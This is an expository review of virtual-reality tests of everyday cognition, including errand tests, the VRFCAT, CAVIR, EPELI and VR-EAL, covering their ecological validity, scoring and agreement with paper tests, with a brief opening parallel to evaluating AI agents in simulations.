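# Virtual-environment tests of everyday cognition: their validation record and what it suggests for testing AI agents in simulations

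## Why psychologists moved everyday tasks into virtual environments

Virtual-environment tests of everyday cognition are computer simulations of ordinary places, such as a supermarket, a kitchen or a street, in which a person does a familiar task while software records their actions. Psychologists began building them in the 1990s, chiefly to assess people whose brain injury or illness might keep them from managing on their own. Most of the tests assess executive functions, the mental abilities used to plan, switch between tasks, hold back responses and keep to a goal. Psychologists wanted tests that showed how someone copes with daily life but kept the fixed conditions and automatic scoring of a laboratory test. Evaluators of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating software) now build mock websites and other simulated workplaces, and they too need to know whether behaviour in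 the simulation carries over to the real setting.

### What the paper tests were for

A neuropsychological test is a fixed task that psychologists give and score in a standard way to infer how well some part of a person's thinking works. The Trail Making Test and the Stroop test, for example, each take only minutes at a desk. In the Trail Making Test, the person draws a line through scattered numbers in order, then does the same on a second sheet while alternating between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B). The extra time the second sheet takes is a rough measure of mental switching. In the Stroop test, the person sees colour words printed in ink of a different colour and must name the ink colour, which means suppressing the habit of reading the word.

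Much of this equipment dates from a time when the main question was where in the brain the damage lay. Parsons (2011), in *Neuropsychological Assessment Using Virtual Environments*, recounts how surgeons sent patients to psychologists to have an injury located, until brain imaging largely took over that job. Clinicians then had to judge how a patient's condition would affect everyday life, and many kept using the old tests to do it. According to Parsons (2015), in *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, experimenters devised one of these tests, the Stroop, to study healthy people, and clinicians borrowed it later. Clinicians who use it to predict everyday behaviour have to infer, in Parsons's example, that a patient who cannot stop reading the colour word may also be unable to resist braking when the light turns red and the car is already partway across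 the junction. That inference is plausible, but the Stroop does not measure how patients drive.

Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, measured how well four common tests predict everyday executive ability. The tests were Trail Making, the Stroop, a word-fluency test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. The researchers assessed everyday ability with the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, a rating scale of daily problems with planning and self-control. Together the four tests accounted for 18 to 20% of the variance in those ratings. Variance measures how widely scores spread, and a share of 20% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between the ratings and the best combination of the four tests. A patient's test results therefore help predict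 their everyday ability, but most of the difference between patients remains unexplained.

Kirkham, Kooijman and colleagues (2024), in *Immersive Virtual Reality–Based Methods for Assessing Executive Functioning*, review possible reasons for the shortfall. The test room is unlike the places where people live, and the tests measure abilities one at a time. Mood matters, and so do the habits people use to compensate at home, such as making lists and setting alarms. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the questionnaire. Parsons notes that rating scales in general correlate only weakly with measures of performance, and no test can agree closely with a noisy rating.

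Paper tests do predict some everyday behaviour. Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues point to extensive research in which executive tests predict how people manage the practical tasks of living independently. Critics nevertheless fault these tests for poor ecological validity, which in neuropsychology means both how closely a test resembles daily life and how well its scores predict behaviour there. Critics can still question how much the tests predict, and for whom. For example, clinicians routinely use the Trail Making Test when they assess fitness to drive, but Kirkham and colleagues cite some studies that found a link with driving and others that found none, particularly among people without a clinical condition.

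### Errands in a real street

A sharper challenge came from patients whose test scores gave little or no warning of their difficulties. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, examined three people with head injuries involving the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests meant to detect frontal damage. Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, add that all three scored above 112 on both the verbal and the performance parts of an IQ test, where 100 is average. Yet they had severe difficulty completing several fairly simple, open-ended jobs in 15 to 30 minutes, and typically spent too long on one. Shallice and Burgess had two tests of this kind. The Six Element Test consisted of six small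 tasks that people could do in any order. In the Multiple Errands Test, a person runs errands in a real shopping area under set rules while an examiner records errors.

The original errands took place on a London street near a neurological hospital. People had to complete tasks such as buying a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. Each errand is easy, but it is hard to decide what to do next without prompting while keeping the remaining errands and the rules in mind. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* reports that such patients have trouble when several courses of action are open, the surroundings do not dictate what to do or when, and they have to move back and forth between tasks, as in shopping or preparing a meal. In a test at a desk, the examiner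 supplies most of the structure that these situations lack by announcing the task and starting and stopping the clock.

*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) describes a test session in detail. The participant carries the errands and nine rules on a clipboard, along with a pen, a phone and ten dollars. If the participant asks for help, the examiner replies either "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best". Higher scores are worse, because participants get a point for each errand they never attempt, each rule they break and each partial failure. Partial failures include misunderstanding what an errand requires and taking too long to choose an item. Two trained raters followed 14 healthy adults around a Toronto department store and agreed almost perfectly in their scoring (coefficients of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement),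 except on how often people used strategies.

Antoniak and colleagues regard the test as a way to observe and count the effects of poor executive function on behaviour, not as a measurement of executive function itself. Finding a loaf of bread in an unfamiliar shop draws on eyesight, memory, reading and confidence with strangers, so an examiner can't tell from a bad score which ability failed. The Stroop test comes closer to isolating one ability, but examiners have to guess what the result means for daily life.

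The evidence for the errands test has grown well beyond the first comparison, of three patients with nine healthy people. Antoniak and colleagues list later studies in which healthy people outperformed groups with brain injury, multiple sclerosis, schizophrenia and other conditions. In *The potential of function-led virtual environments for ecologically valid measures*, Parsons, Carlew and colleagues (2015) cite work in which the errands test detected everyday difficulties better than traditional tests did.

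The broader pattern of normal test scores and a disordered life has been documented in fewer cases than its fame suggests. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, found 28 relevant documents in a literature search. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position papers, which relied on a handful of case studies from 1936 to 1986. There is also some group evidence. Chau and colleagues describe a study of 18 patients with damage at the very front of the brain, who generally performed normally on a standard planning puzzle but planned badly when arranging a trip for an imaginary couple within cost and time limits. Newstead and colleagues accept that traditional tests miss some deficits that follow frontal damage. Nobody seems to have established how common patients with normal scores and disordered lives are.

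### Why a shop makes a poor laboratory

The realism of the errands test also makes it awkward to use. The same shop is a different test on a Tuesday morning than on the Saturday before Christmas. A queue at the till may take up time, the cheap loaf may sell out, or an assistant may point the patient to the right aisle. If a patient does badly, the examiner cannot be sure how much of the score is due to the injury and how much to conditions in the shop that day.

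The test also has practical drawbacks. Parsons and colleagues repeat a list from earlier researchers: the test takes a long time, participants need transport, local businesses have to consent, the experimenter has little control, and the tasks are hard to adapt for another clinic. Some patients cannot take part at all, because they have limited mobility or because their behaviour in public would cause difficulties for them or others.

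The need to adapt the tasks to each site is the most serious problem for the test as a measure. Hospitals and shopping centres differ in layout and in what they sell, so each site has needed its own version, and it is hard to show that finding a stamp in one building is as difficult as finding a birthday card in another. Scores from different sites are therefore difficult to compare, and each version has only a little evidence about its reliability. Antoniak and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing errands that would work in any large department store, but the raters still had to check beforehand that the store had every item in stock. The outside experts they consulted wanted to drop the traditional errand of posting something, since many department stores have no postal counter and people post far fewer things than they did in 1991. The suggested replacement was returning an item to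 customer service.

### The quarrel over control and realism

Psychologists had already argued over this trade-off in research on memory. In 1978 Ulric Neisser opened a conference on practical aspects of memory by criticizing the profession for its "thundering silence" on questions that interest ordinary people, such as why appointments are hard to remember. Neisser argued that laboratory experiments used artificial settings and measures with few counterparts in everyday life, and that their results did not generalize beyond the laboratory.

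Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied that chemistry would not have advanced if chemists had given up test tubes to watch what happens in bakeries. They argued that a lifelike method does not guarantee results that generalise. Their best example is older research on whether people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Studies of real events, often from a Christmas holiday, tended to find that they do. Studies with material made up in the laboratory tended to find that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant items better than neutral ones. But people may think about happy holidays more often, and the real-life studies could not separate the effect of pleasantness from the effect of that extra practice. Banaji and Crowder agreed that lifelike methods with general results would be best, but where researchers must choose, they would give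 up lifelike methods before general results.

One of the replies, *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), objected to the comparison with chemistry because people, unlike chemicals, select, alter and create the situations they act in. The errands test supports this objection to some extent, since the patients have to organise the afternoon themselves and much of what goes wrong is in how they do it.

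Banaji and Crowder argued for control because they wanted to find general principles of memory. A clinician wants to know how a particular patient will manage in a particular kitchen, and a principle that holds for people on average may not help much with that. But clinicians need control too, because a test score that depends on the length of a queue is a poor measure of the patient's ability.

Virtual environments seemed to offer both the realism of everyday tasks and the control of a laboratory. A simulated shop can have the same layout, stock and number of other shoppers for every patient in every clinic. The experimenter can make a phone ring at a chosen moment, software logs each movement, and nobody has to travel or ask a shopkeeper's permission. Researchers had built a virtual errands test by 2001. Parsons reports that Albert Rizzo, an early advocate, thought the technology should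 do more than automate older tests, and links this view to Neisser's complaint that laboratory findings do not generalize to everyday life. Parsons also takes the other side's warning seriously, and says that much of the early work focused on making simulations lifelike and did too little to check what the scores predict, which probably produced "attractive simulations" of no proven use.

### Resemblance, prediction and how a test begins

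That warning depends on a distinction between two parts of ecological validity, resemblance and prediction. Resemblance (often called verisimilitude) is how closely a test's demands match those of the everyday task it represents. Prediction (veridicality) is how well test scores forecast or track a person's functioning outside the test. A designer can judge resemblance by comparing the test with the task, but establishing prediction requires information about how the people who took the test function in daily life.

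A test that resembles everyday tasks may predict how people perform them, but this needs checking for each new test. Parsons cites a review in which tests modelled on daily life related more consistently to everyday outcomes than traditional paper tests did. However, Suchy and colleagues describe the link between resemblance and prediction as an assumption behind one such test, a paper version of the six-task exercise. A test can also predict a task it doesn't resemble, as the Trail Making Test sometimes does with driving.

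A construct-led test aims to isolate one mental ability, such as attention. A function-led test starts from an everyday activity, such as shopping, and works back to the steps it involves and how they can go wrong. The errands test is the standard example of a function-led test. In 2006, Paul Burgess and colleagues called for more tests of this kind.

A virtual setting does not make a test function-led. Parsons and colleagues complain that many virtual tests only move construct-led tasks into a virtual environment. In one early example, patients found their way out of a virtual building by choosing doors according to shape, colour or number of portholes, and the rule changed after a run of successes. This is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test with doors in place of cards. It may hold a patient's interest better than the card version, but it doesn't resemble how people usually leave a building.

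### The same scores or the same ranking

A simulated shop, unlike a paper test, raises the question of whether people behave in it as they would in a real shop. Researchers, including those who work with driving simulators, distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulation has absolute validity if it gives the same scores as the real setting, and relative validity if it ranks people in the same order or shows the same differences between groups or conditions.

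The invented figures below show how much these can differ. Four people run errands in a real shop and in two simulations of it. The figures are error counts, so lower is better.

| Person | Real shop | Virtual shop A | Virtual shop B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Dev | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In virtual shop A, the average score is the same as in the real shop, so a study that compared only the averages would find no difference and might report absolute validity. But individual people's scores don't match. Carla, who came third in the real shop, comes first in the virtual one, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. In virtual shop B, everybody makes five more errors than in the real shop, perhaps because the controls are clumsy. The average is therefore five errors too high, but people rank in the same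 order and the correlation is 1.

If each person had scored the same in both places, the ranking would have matched too. Absolute validity for individuals therefore guarantees relative validity, but absolute validity for a group average does not, so it matters whether a study compared averages, individuals or both.

Now suppose Ana and Ben are healthy and Carla and Dev have brain injuries. In the real shop, the patients average four more errors than the healthy pair (7 against 3). Virtual shop B shows the same four-error difference (12 against 8). In virtual shop A, the patients average two fewer errors than the healthy pair.

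Which failing matters more depends on how the scores will be used. Shop B works well for comparing groups or finding the person who needs help most, while shop A is useless for both. But suppose a clinic has learned from the real errands test that more than seven errors is a sign of trouble. In the real shop, only Dev exceeds seven. In shop B, Ben, Carla and Dev all do, so shop B needs its own threshold, based on people who have taken the virtual version. In shop A, Dev stays within the limit but Ben exceeds it, even though he made only four errors in the real shop. A new threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that flags Dev also flags Ben.

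## How the virtual shop, kitchen and apartment tests work

A virtual shopping test can let people choose what to do next, as the errands test does, or lead them through the trip one step at a time. The Virtual Reality Functional Capacity Assessment Tool (VRFCAT) simulates a trip to buy food and leads people through it step by step. Drug companies use it in trials of treatments for the cognitive problems that come with schizophrenia. Functional capacity is what a person can do in a test situation, rather than what they do in daily life.

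### A shopping trip in twelve steps

The participant sees a kitchen on a tablet, as if standing in it, and responds by touching the screen. *Virtual Reality Functional Capacity Assessment Tool (VRFCAT-SL) in Parkinson's Disease* (Turner, Atkins and Keefe, 2021) describes a task in which the participant has a recipe and checks which ingredients are already in the kitchen. They use a timetable to find a bus to the grocery shop, buy what is missing and find a bus home. They need exact change for the food and both buses. The trip consists of 12 objectives, some of which take a single action, such as leaving the flat.

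Participants first complete a short tutorial to get used to the controls. The session takes about 30 minutes, according to Klein, Horan and colleagues (2026), in *Content Validity and Psychometric Properties Assessment of the Virtual Reality Functional Capacity Assessment Tool*. The software gives the instructions, keeps time and counts errors, while a trained examiner helps with technical problems and encourages the participant to finish. If a participant spends 300 seconds on an objective or makes six errors, the program moves them to the next objective and records the full 300 seconds. Harvey, Keefe and colleagues (2024), in *Migration of digital functional capacity assessments from device resident to cloud-based delivery*, put the error limit at five, so either the rule has changed between versions or one of the descriptions is wrong.

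Every VRFCAT participant does the objectives in the same order. This makes scores easier to compare, but it removes much of what made the errands test hard, because participants never have to decide, for example, whether to check the cupboard or catch the bus first.

Some virtual shops stay closer to the original errands test. *Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions* (Borgnis, Baglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a version set in the V-Mall, a simulated supermarket with up to 60 products in each aisle. A camera picks up participants' arm movements, so they can reach out and touch the goods, which the designers made from photographs of real items. The therapist chooses the products and arranges the shelves. Background music plays, with occasional announcements of special offers.

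### From seconds to a score

The main VRFCAT score is the total time a participant spends working on the 12 objectives, excluding time spent listening to instructions or reading error messages. The table below gives invented times for Ruth, who is 68. She completes every objective except paying for the groceries, where she makes her sixth error after 140 seconds.

| Objective | Seconds recorded |
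|---|---|
| Pick up the recipe | 15 |
| Search the kitchen for ingredients | 95 |
| Cross off ingredients, pick up the timetable | 110 |
| Pick up the wallet | 12 |
| Leave the flat | 8 |
| Catch the bus | 70 |
| Pay the fare | 65 |
| Choose an aisle | 25 |
| Find the groceries | 190 |
| Pay for the groceries | 300 (moved on after six errors) |
| Catch the bus home | 60 |
| Pay the fare | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 |

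A total of 1,000 seconds means little without other people's times to compare it with. Testers therefore convert it to a T-score. On this scale the average healthy person gets 50, and every standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's times spread around the average) is worth 10 points. Slower people score lower:

T = 50 − 10 × (participant's time − average time) ÷ standard deviation

WCG (2023), a clinical trials company whose staff work on the test, reports an average of 832.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 213.1 for 67 healthy adults aged 55 to 94 who used a tablet. With those figures, Ruth's score is 50 − 10 × (1,000 − 832.2) ÷ 213.1, or about 42. Her official score might differ, because the test's norms (reference scores from healthy people) vary by age and sex.

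The rule about failed objectives adds a 160-second penalty to Ruth's total, worth about 7.5 points on her T-score. If the program had recorded the 140 seconds she actually spent trying to pay, her total would have been 840 seconds and her T-score 49.6, almost exactly average. Someone who completed every objective but worked slowly could also take 1,000 seconds and get the same score as Ruth, although the two might need quite different help.

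The program also reports errors and failed objectives, which would distinguish these two people. In VeraSci's *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA) Qualification Program DDT COA #000107*, a letter to the US drug regulator, the test's developers say they chose total time as the main outcome because it had the best statistical properties. Healthy people make too few errors for an error count to separate them well. WCG's tablet group averaged 2.4 errors and 0.4 failed objectives over the whole trip.

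Ruth's score also depends on the comparison group. A second WCG sample of 325 healthy adults in the same age range used a computer and mouse and took 889.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 217.4. Compared with them, Ruth scores about 45. Older adults tend to be quicker with a touchscreen than with a mouse, which may explain the gap between the samples, but WCG tested different people on each device, so its results can't confirm this.

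Age can affect how a completion time is scored more than the device does. *Validation of the virtual reality functional capacity assessment tool (VRFCAT)* (González-Blanch, López-Carrilero and colleagues, 2025) gives Spanish norms by age and education. By these norms, a 35-year-old with 12 years of education who takes 775 seconds is slower than about 90% of comparable healthy people. Compared with WCG's older tablet users, the same time would give a T-score of about 53, which is better than average.

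Some scores are so low that they are hard to interpret as levels of ability. Klein and colleagues report T-scores below −100 in trials of adults aged 18 to 50 with schizophrenia, more than 15 standard deviations below the healthy average. Even failing all 12 objectives, for a total of 3,600 seconds, would give a T-score of about −80 when compared with WCG's older adults, so the norms for younger adults presumably have a lower average time, a narrower spread or both. Klein and colleagues suggest that some of the lowest scorers misunderstood the instructions, and that inattention or mistakes by examiners may have made this worse.

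### A kitchen with five tests in it

In the Cognition Assessment in Virtual Reality (CAVIR), the participant wears a headset that shows a kitchen all around them, and a recorded voice guides them through five subtasks in about 15 minutes. *Virtual reality-based cognitive screening in psychiatry* (Jespersen, Lindhardsen and colleagues, 2025) pairs each subtask with a mental ability. The participant memorises a list of ingredients (verbal memory) and plans the steps of preparing a meal (executive functions). They add the right ingredients to a pot as fast as they can, using a key that pairs ingredients with symbols (processing speed), and memorise where the utensils and cutlery are (working memory). Then they keep the food from burning by noticing the sights and sounds that matter and ignoring the rest (sustained attention).

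Despite its kitchen setting, CAVIR is closer to a construct-led test than it first appears. In one subtask, people look up carrots on a symbol key, which they wouldn't do at home. This is much like the Digit Symbol Coding Task, a desk test in which people match symbols to numbers against the clock. Watching food so that it doesn't burn is nearer to real cooking, though a cook would usually be doing something else at the same time.

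The total score is the sum of the five subtask scores, after the researchers reverse the working-memory score, where a lower number is better. Among 70 healthy people the average total was 78, with about 40 points from the speed subtask and about 6 from the planning subtask. Speed scores also varied most from person to person, so somebody who plans well but works slowly could get a worse total than somebody quick who plans badly. Jespersen and colleagues propose treating a total of 64 or less as a sign of possible impairment, but a psychologist interested mainly in planning would have to look at the planning score separately.

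### Chores without a set method

EPELI (Executive Performance in Everyday Living) gives children more freedom. They do chores in a virtual apartment with a kitchen, a living room, a bathroom and two bedrooms. Before each round, a dragon describes the chores, which the child must then remember and carry out. *Eye movement behavior in a real-world virtual reality task reveals ADHD* (2022) reports a total of 70 chores in 13 rounds, with five or six per round. The apartment contains 290 objects relevant to scoring, but the child needs only 47 of them. Every other round adds distracting sights and sounds.

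In *A naturalistic virtual reality task reveals difficulties in time-based prospective memory* (2025), the child wears a headset and sits on a revolving chair for safety. They look around by turning their head, and pick up an object by pointing a hand controller at it and clicking. To check the time, they raise or tilt the controller slightly and look at it, which brings up a clock face that fills with red over 60 seconds. Because checking the time requires this gesture, the program can count the checks, whereas an observer in a real home would have to guess from the direction of the child's eyes.

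*Quantifying ADHD Symptoms in Open-Ended Everyday Life Contexts* (2021), the first EPELI study, describes a game designed to give children a shared goal but no fixed way of reaching it. Children plan their own movements around the apartment while the software records both useful and useless actions. Two children may both finish their chores, one by going straight to the right objects and the other after picking up many unrelated toys in the bedroom. A score based only on completed chores would be the same for both.

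Seesjärvi, Puhakka and colleagues (2022) examined eight measures from the game *EPELI* in 77 children aged 9 to 13 without a developmental disorder. Six had acceptable internal consistency, meaning that a child's results in different parts of the game agreed reasonably well. These included the number of chores done correctly, the total number of actions, clock checks, controller movement and how efficiently the child moved around. An open-ended task gives researchers more behaviour to measure, but they have to show that each measure reflects something stable about the child.

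### A day's errands in a headset

The Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL) builds a battery of tests into one day's activities. It focuses on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, and also tests other kinds of memory, attention and planning. *How immersive virtual reality methods may meet the criteria* (Kourtesis and MacPherson, 2021) lists its 22 scenes. Near the start, participants receive the day's errands and a shopping list and plan a route. They then make breakfast, take their medication and collect things from the living room, and must remember to take a chocolate pie out of the oven.

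Later they must phone a friend called Rose at the right time, do the supermarket shopping, collect a carrot cake from the bakery and return a red book to the library. Back home, they must give a spare set of keys to Alex, put the shopping away and take their medication again. Some of these jobs depend on an event, such as arriving home, and others on the time. The delay between hearing about a job and doing it also varies, so researchers can compare memory over short and long delays.

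Other scenes look more like laboratory tasks. The participant has to spot posters on both sides of the road while travelling along it, and later to detect sounds from the left and right. These scenes measure visual and auditory attention. They fit into the story, but people wouldn't normally do these tasks on the way to the shops.

The battery takes about 70 minutes, and nine of the 22 scenes are tutorials. The tutorials alternate with the story, so participants learn how to cook just before they make breakfast and how to collect shopping just before they reach the supermarket. This reduces the chance that a bad score reflects trouble with the controls. But unlike at home, participants get a lesson before most of the main tasks. When they finish, the program writes the scores to a text file.

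### A lifelike classroom and a letter test

The virtual classroom looks as realistic as any of these places, but the task in it is a laboratory task. Parsons, Carlew and Rizzo describe the test in *A Review of Virtual Classroom Environments for Neuropsychological Assessment*. The participant, usually a child, wears a headset and sees the room from a desk near the middle, with other pupils, a teacher and a window in view. Letters appear one after another on the blackboard. The child must click a mouse when an X follows an A and do nothing for any other letter.

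This is a continuous performance test, which clinicians commonly use to assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The program counts omission errors, where the child misses a target, and commission errors, where the child clicks at the wrong letter. Psychologists usually interpret omissions as inattention and commissions as hyperactivity. Sensors on the head, arms and legs can also record how much the child fidgets.

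During the letter task, a school bus drives past, a book falls, children pass notes, a paper plane flies by, the principal comes in and somebody sneezes. The researcher can switch these distractions on or off without changing the task. If a child makes ten errors without distractions and twenty with them, the researcher can reasonably attribute the extra errors to the distractions, provided the order of the two sessions doesn't explain the difference. A teacher watching a real class could not tell whether a child lost focus because of a passing bus or a dull lesson.

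The distractions are like those in a school, but schoolwork seldom consists of waiting for an X after an A. A child might ignore the bus during a ten-minute letter task and still fail to follow a story, or the other way round. Parsons, Carlew and Rizzo therefore go too far when they conclude that being able to vary the room's complexity lets psychologists generalise from the test to a child's real-world functioning.

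### Very different equipment under one name

The VRFCAT is a virtual reality test that usually runs on a tablet rather than a headset. Its first version ran on a desktop computer with a mouse. Seesjärvi and colleagues call virtual reality on a flat screen non-immersive, and reserve "immersive" for headsets, which fill more of the visual field and give a sense of depth. But Horan, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, call the tablet version of the VRFCAT "semi-immersive".

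A single test can exist in several forms. EPELI began as a headset game, but *Assessment of goal-directed behavior with the 3D videogame EPELI* covers an adult version that people play over the web. CAVIR needs only its headset, whereas VR-EAL also needs a powerful computer and about five square metres of floor space. Kourtesis and MacPherson advise against using VR-EAL without a trained person present, and note that the equipment may cost more than an individual can afford.

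These practical differences affect how much evidence there is for each kind of test. Horan and colleagues find that, in schizophrenia research, single laboratories have mostly tried the equipment-heavy simulations on small groups, while the tablet tests have been used in large international trials and have much more evidence behind them. Citing the VRFCAT's record in support of a headset test therefore requires caution.

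### What designers gain

Designers can repeat events exactly, such as the sneeze in the virtual classroom. They can also present hazards safely, so an examiner can see whether someone forgets food on a virtual stove without risking a fire.

Software can log every object a person touches in a virtual task and when they touch it, which saves a great deal of scoring work. *The Virtual Kitchen Challenge—Version 2* (2026), which presents a simulated breakfast and lunch task, describes how real-world tasks are scored. To catch subtle errors and inefficiencies, researchers have to film the session and train people to code the video from detailed instructions. They can score some tasks quickly as pass or fail, but those scores are less sensitive to mild difficulties.

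A log still doesn't always show why a participant did something. If a participant stops for 40 seconds in front of the bus timetable, they may be confused, checking their answer or looking for their glasses. An examiner watching them might be able to tell which, but the program records the same 40-second pause in each case.

Parallel forms let researchers test the same person repeatedly. The six forms of the VRFCAT have the same structure but different recipes, shopping lists, bus times and fares. In the trials that Klein and colleagues analysed, participants took the test up to four times over about six months without repeating a form. CAVIR has two versions. New forms stop people from remembering the answers, but the test is still less novel the second time, and people can still remember what it requires, such as having exact change.

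Software is also easier to update than physical props. Horan and colleagues give the example of a test from the 1990s in which people pretend to pay bills by paper cheque and call directory assistance on a landline. But developers still have to make the updates, and requiring exact change for the bus is already outdated in cities where passengers tap a card. VeraSci has changed the shopping tasks and means of transport for versions in other countries.

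### What the simulation leaves out

Ruth failed to pay for her groceries, and the program sent her to catch the bus home anyway. This rule is useful because otherwise one failure would end the test, and nobody would learn whether Ruth could manage the last two objectives. In a real shop she would have had to ask for help, put something back or leave without the food. Losing money or missing dinner might also have made her more careful or more flustered. In the simulation no real money is at stake, and a mistake only uses up time and lowers her score.

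Strangers are also mostly missing from virtual tests, which reproduce people less fully than shelves and stoves. VR-EAL has simulated characters and EPELI has its dragon, but neither test includes an impatient queue or a shop assistant who mishears. Horan and colleagues observe that everyday problems often carry social and emotional meaning, which traditional tests avoid.

The tests also require less physical effort. On a tablet, a trip across town takes a few touches, with no heavy bags or walk from the bus stop, and EPELI players stay seated. This clearly helps people who cannot walk far to show what they can plan and remember. However, a good score does not establish whether they would still think clearly after carrying the shopping home.

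Simulations also narrow people's choices. In real life, someone with no milk can borrow some from a neighbour, cook something else or order a takeaway. The VRFCAT allows none of these, and a participant can succeed only by doing what the designers expected. In EPELI, children choose their own route through the apartment, but the dragon tells them which chores to do, whereas at home people often have to notice for themselves that something needs doing.

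Some of these omissions are deliberate. Whether someone does their own shopping depends on whether they have money and a shop nearby, whether a relative does it for them and whether they want to go. A drug that improves thinking may change none of these things during a trial of a few months. Researchers leave them out because they hope to detect an improvement in ability before it shows in daily life. VeraSci acknowledges that people who do well could perform the tasks if they had the chance and wanted to, but may not do so. Klein and colleagues add that ability in the simulation and performance in a real setting are quite likely to differ. A clinician deciding whether a patient can live alone needs to know both what the patient can do and what they will do unprompted, and the VRFCAT measures only the first.

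## Agreement with paper tests and the effects of headsets and controls

To find out which abilities produced a slow time on the VRFCAT or a low planning score on CAVIR, developers usually give the same people an established test at about the same time and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation is the new test's concurrent validity. The evidence is convenient to collect because researchers don't have to observe participants in a shop or question their carers.

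### How closely the scores agree

Lee, Kim and Park (2024), in *Concurrent Validity of Virtual Reality-Based Assessment of Executive Function*, combined the results for executive functions. From 1,605 articles published between 2013 and 2023 they kept nine studies, with 615 participants in all. Researchers who average correlations usually convert them first to Fisher's z, a scale on which the margin of error depends only on sample size. The average z was 0.454, with a 95% interval of 0.285 to 0.623. This formula turns z back into an ordinary correlation, r:

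r = (e²ᶻ − 1) ÷ (e²ᶻ + 1)

The correlation between the virtual and established measures is 0.425, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.55, so they share about 18% of their variance. Someone who does better than 84% of people on the established measure would, on average, do better than only about 66% on the virtual one.

The correlations in the nine studies average 0.43, but they vary more than chance would explain. Lee and colleagues estimate that 75% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Two tests in their analysis show how widely the results differ. According to Kirkham and colleagues, average scores in the CAVIR kitchen correlated 0.26 with a set of executive tests among 121 people, while the planning task in VR-EAL correlated 0.80 with a planning task on paper.

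The average may also be too high. Small studies with weak correlations are less likely to be published, and if they are missing, the published small studies will show stronger correlations than the large ones. Lee and colleagues found this pattern, and it was statistically significant. It was no longer significant after they removed four studies with doubtful recruitment, and they concluded that the weaker studies had caused most of the bias and might have inflated the average. But removing those studies raised the average z from 0.454 to 0.485. With only five studies left, the check for publication bias would probably have missed any that remained.

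Lee and colleagues also analysed three abilities separately. The table gives their results as ordinary correlations.

| Ability | Typical paper test | Studies | z | r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Trail Making, Part A | 5 | 0.618 | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| Flexibility | Trail Making, Part B | 5 | 0.498 | 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Inhibition | Stroop | 2 | 0.282 | 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.45 |

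Agreement looks best for attention and worst for inhibition (holding back a response), but the intervals overlap so much that a few more studies could easily change the order.

The overall average also mixes two kinds of comparison. Lee and colleagues describe all the established measures as paper-and-pencil tests, but two of the nine studies compared EPELI with the BRIEF, a questionnaire in which parents rate their child's everyday executive problems. A correlation with the BRIEF is evidence about behaviour at home rather than about performance on another test, such as the Stroop. The link with the BRIEF may not be stable. In *Assessing goal-directed behavior in virtual reality with the neuropsychological task EPELI*, Seesjärvi, Laine and colleagues (2023) had 72 children play the game twice, once in a headset and once on a flat screen. The children's efficiency scores correlated with their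 parents' ratings only the first time they played.

Lee and colleagues found no detectable difference in agreement with paper tests between virtual copies of such tests, like the Trail Making Test, and virtual everyday settings, like a kitchen (p = 0.546), although the copies might be expected to agree better. The comparison included nine studies with widely scattered results, so it could have missed a large difference. It does not show that a virtual kitchen and a copied desk test measure the same thing.

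*The Validity of Virtual Reality-Based Neuropsychological Assessment Measures* (Neguț, 2015), an earlier and broader analysis, found a slightly higher average correlation of 0.51, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.68, across 14 studies and 553 people. It covered memory and other abilities as well as executive functions, and compared virtual tests with both paper and computerised ones. Its studies varied even more than those of Lee and colleagues.

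### Agreement between lifelike tests

The correlation of 0.80 for VR-EAL comes from *Validation of the Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL)* (2020), in which 41 people took both the headset battery and a long set of paper tests. VR-EAL scores correlated with the matching paper scores, and the headset session was shorter. With 41 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 is about 0.65 to 0.89, so the agreement on planning was clearly strong.

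Many of the paper tests in this comparison were themselves lifelike. The researchers checked planning against a task from the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome, memory against the Rivermead Behavioural Memory Test, and two kinds of attention against the Test of Everyday Attention. Neguț describes all three batteries as attempts to imitate everyday demands. In the paper planning task, people draw the route they would walk to find keys lost in a field. In VR-EAL, they draw a route round a city on a three-dimensional board. Two route-drawing tasks should agree more closely than a shopping trip and the Stroop test would. The result is good evidence that VR-EAL can replace these paper tests, but it doesn't show that VR-EAL improves on them.

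The validation study also credits VR-EAL with "enhanced ecological validity", because participants rated the virtual tasks as more like real life than the paper ones. These ratings are useful evidence of resemblance, but they don't test whether VR-EAL scores predict everyday functioning. It is common to claim ecological validity without relying on prediction. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) covers 32 articles that claimed ecological validity for a new lifelike test. In 13 of them, the claim rested on evidence other than prediction, such as participants' feedback, differences between groups or correlations with other measures.

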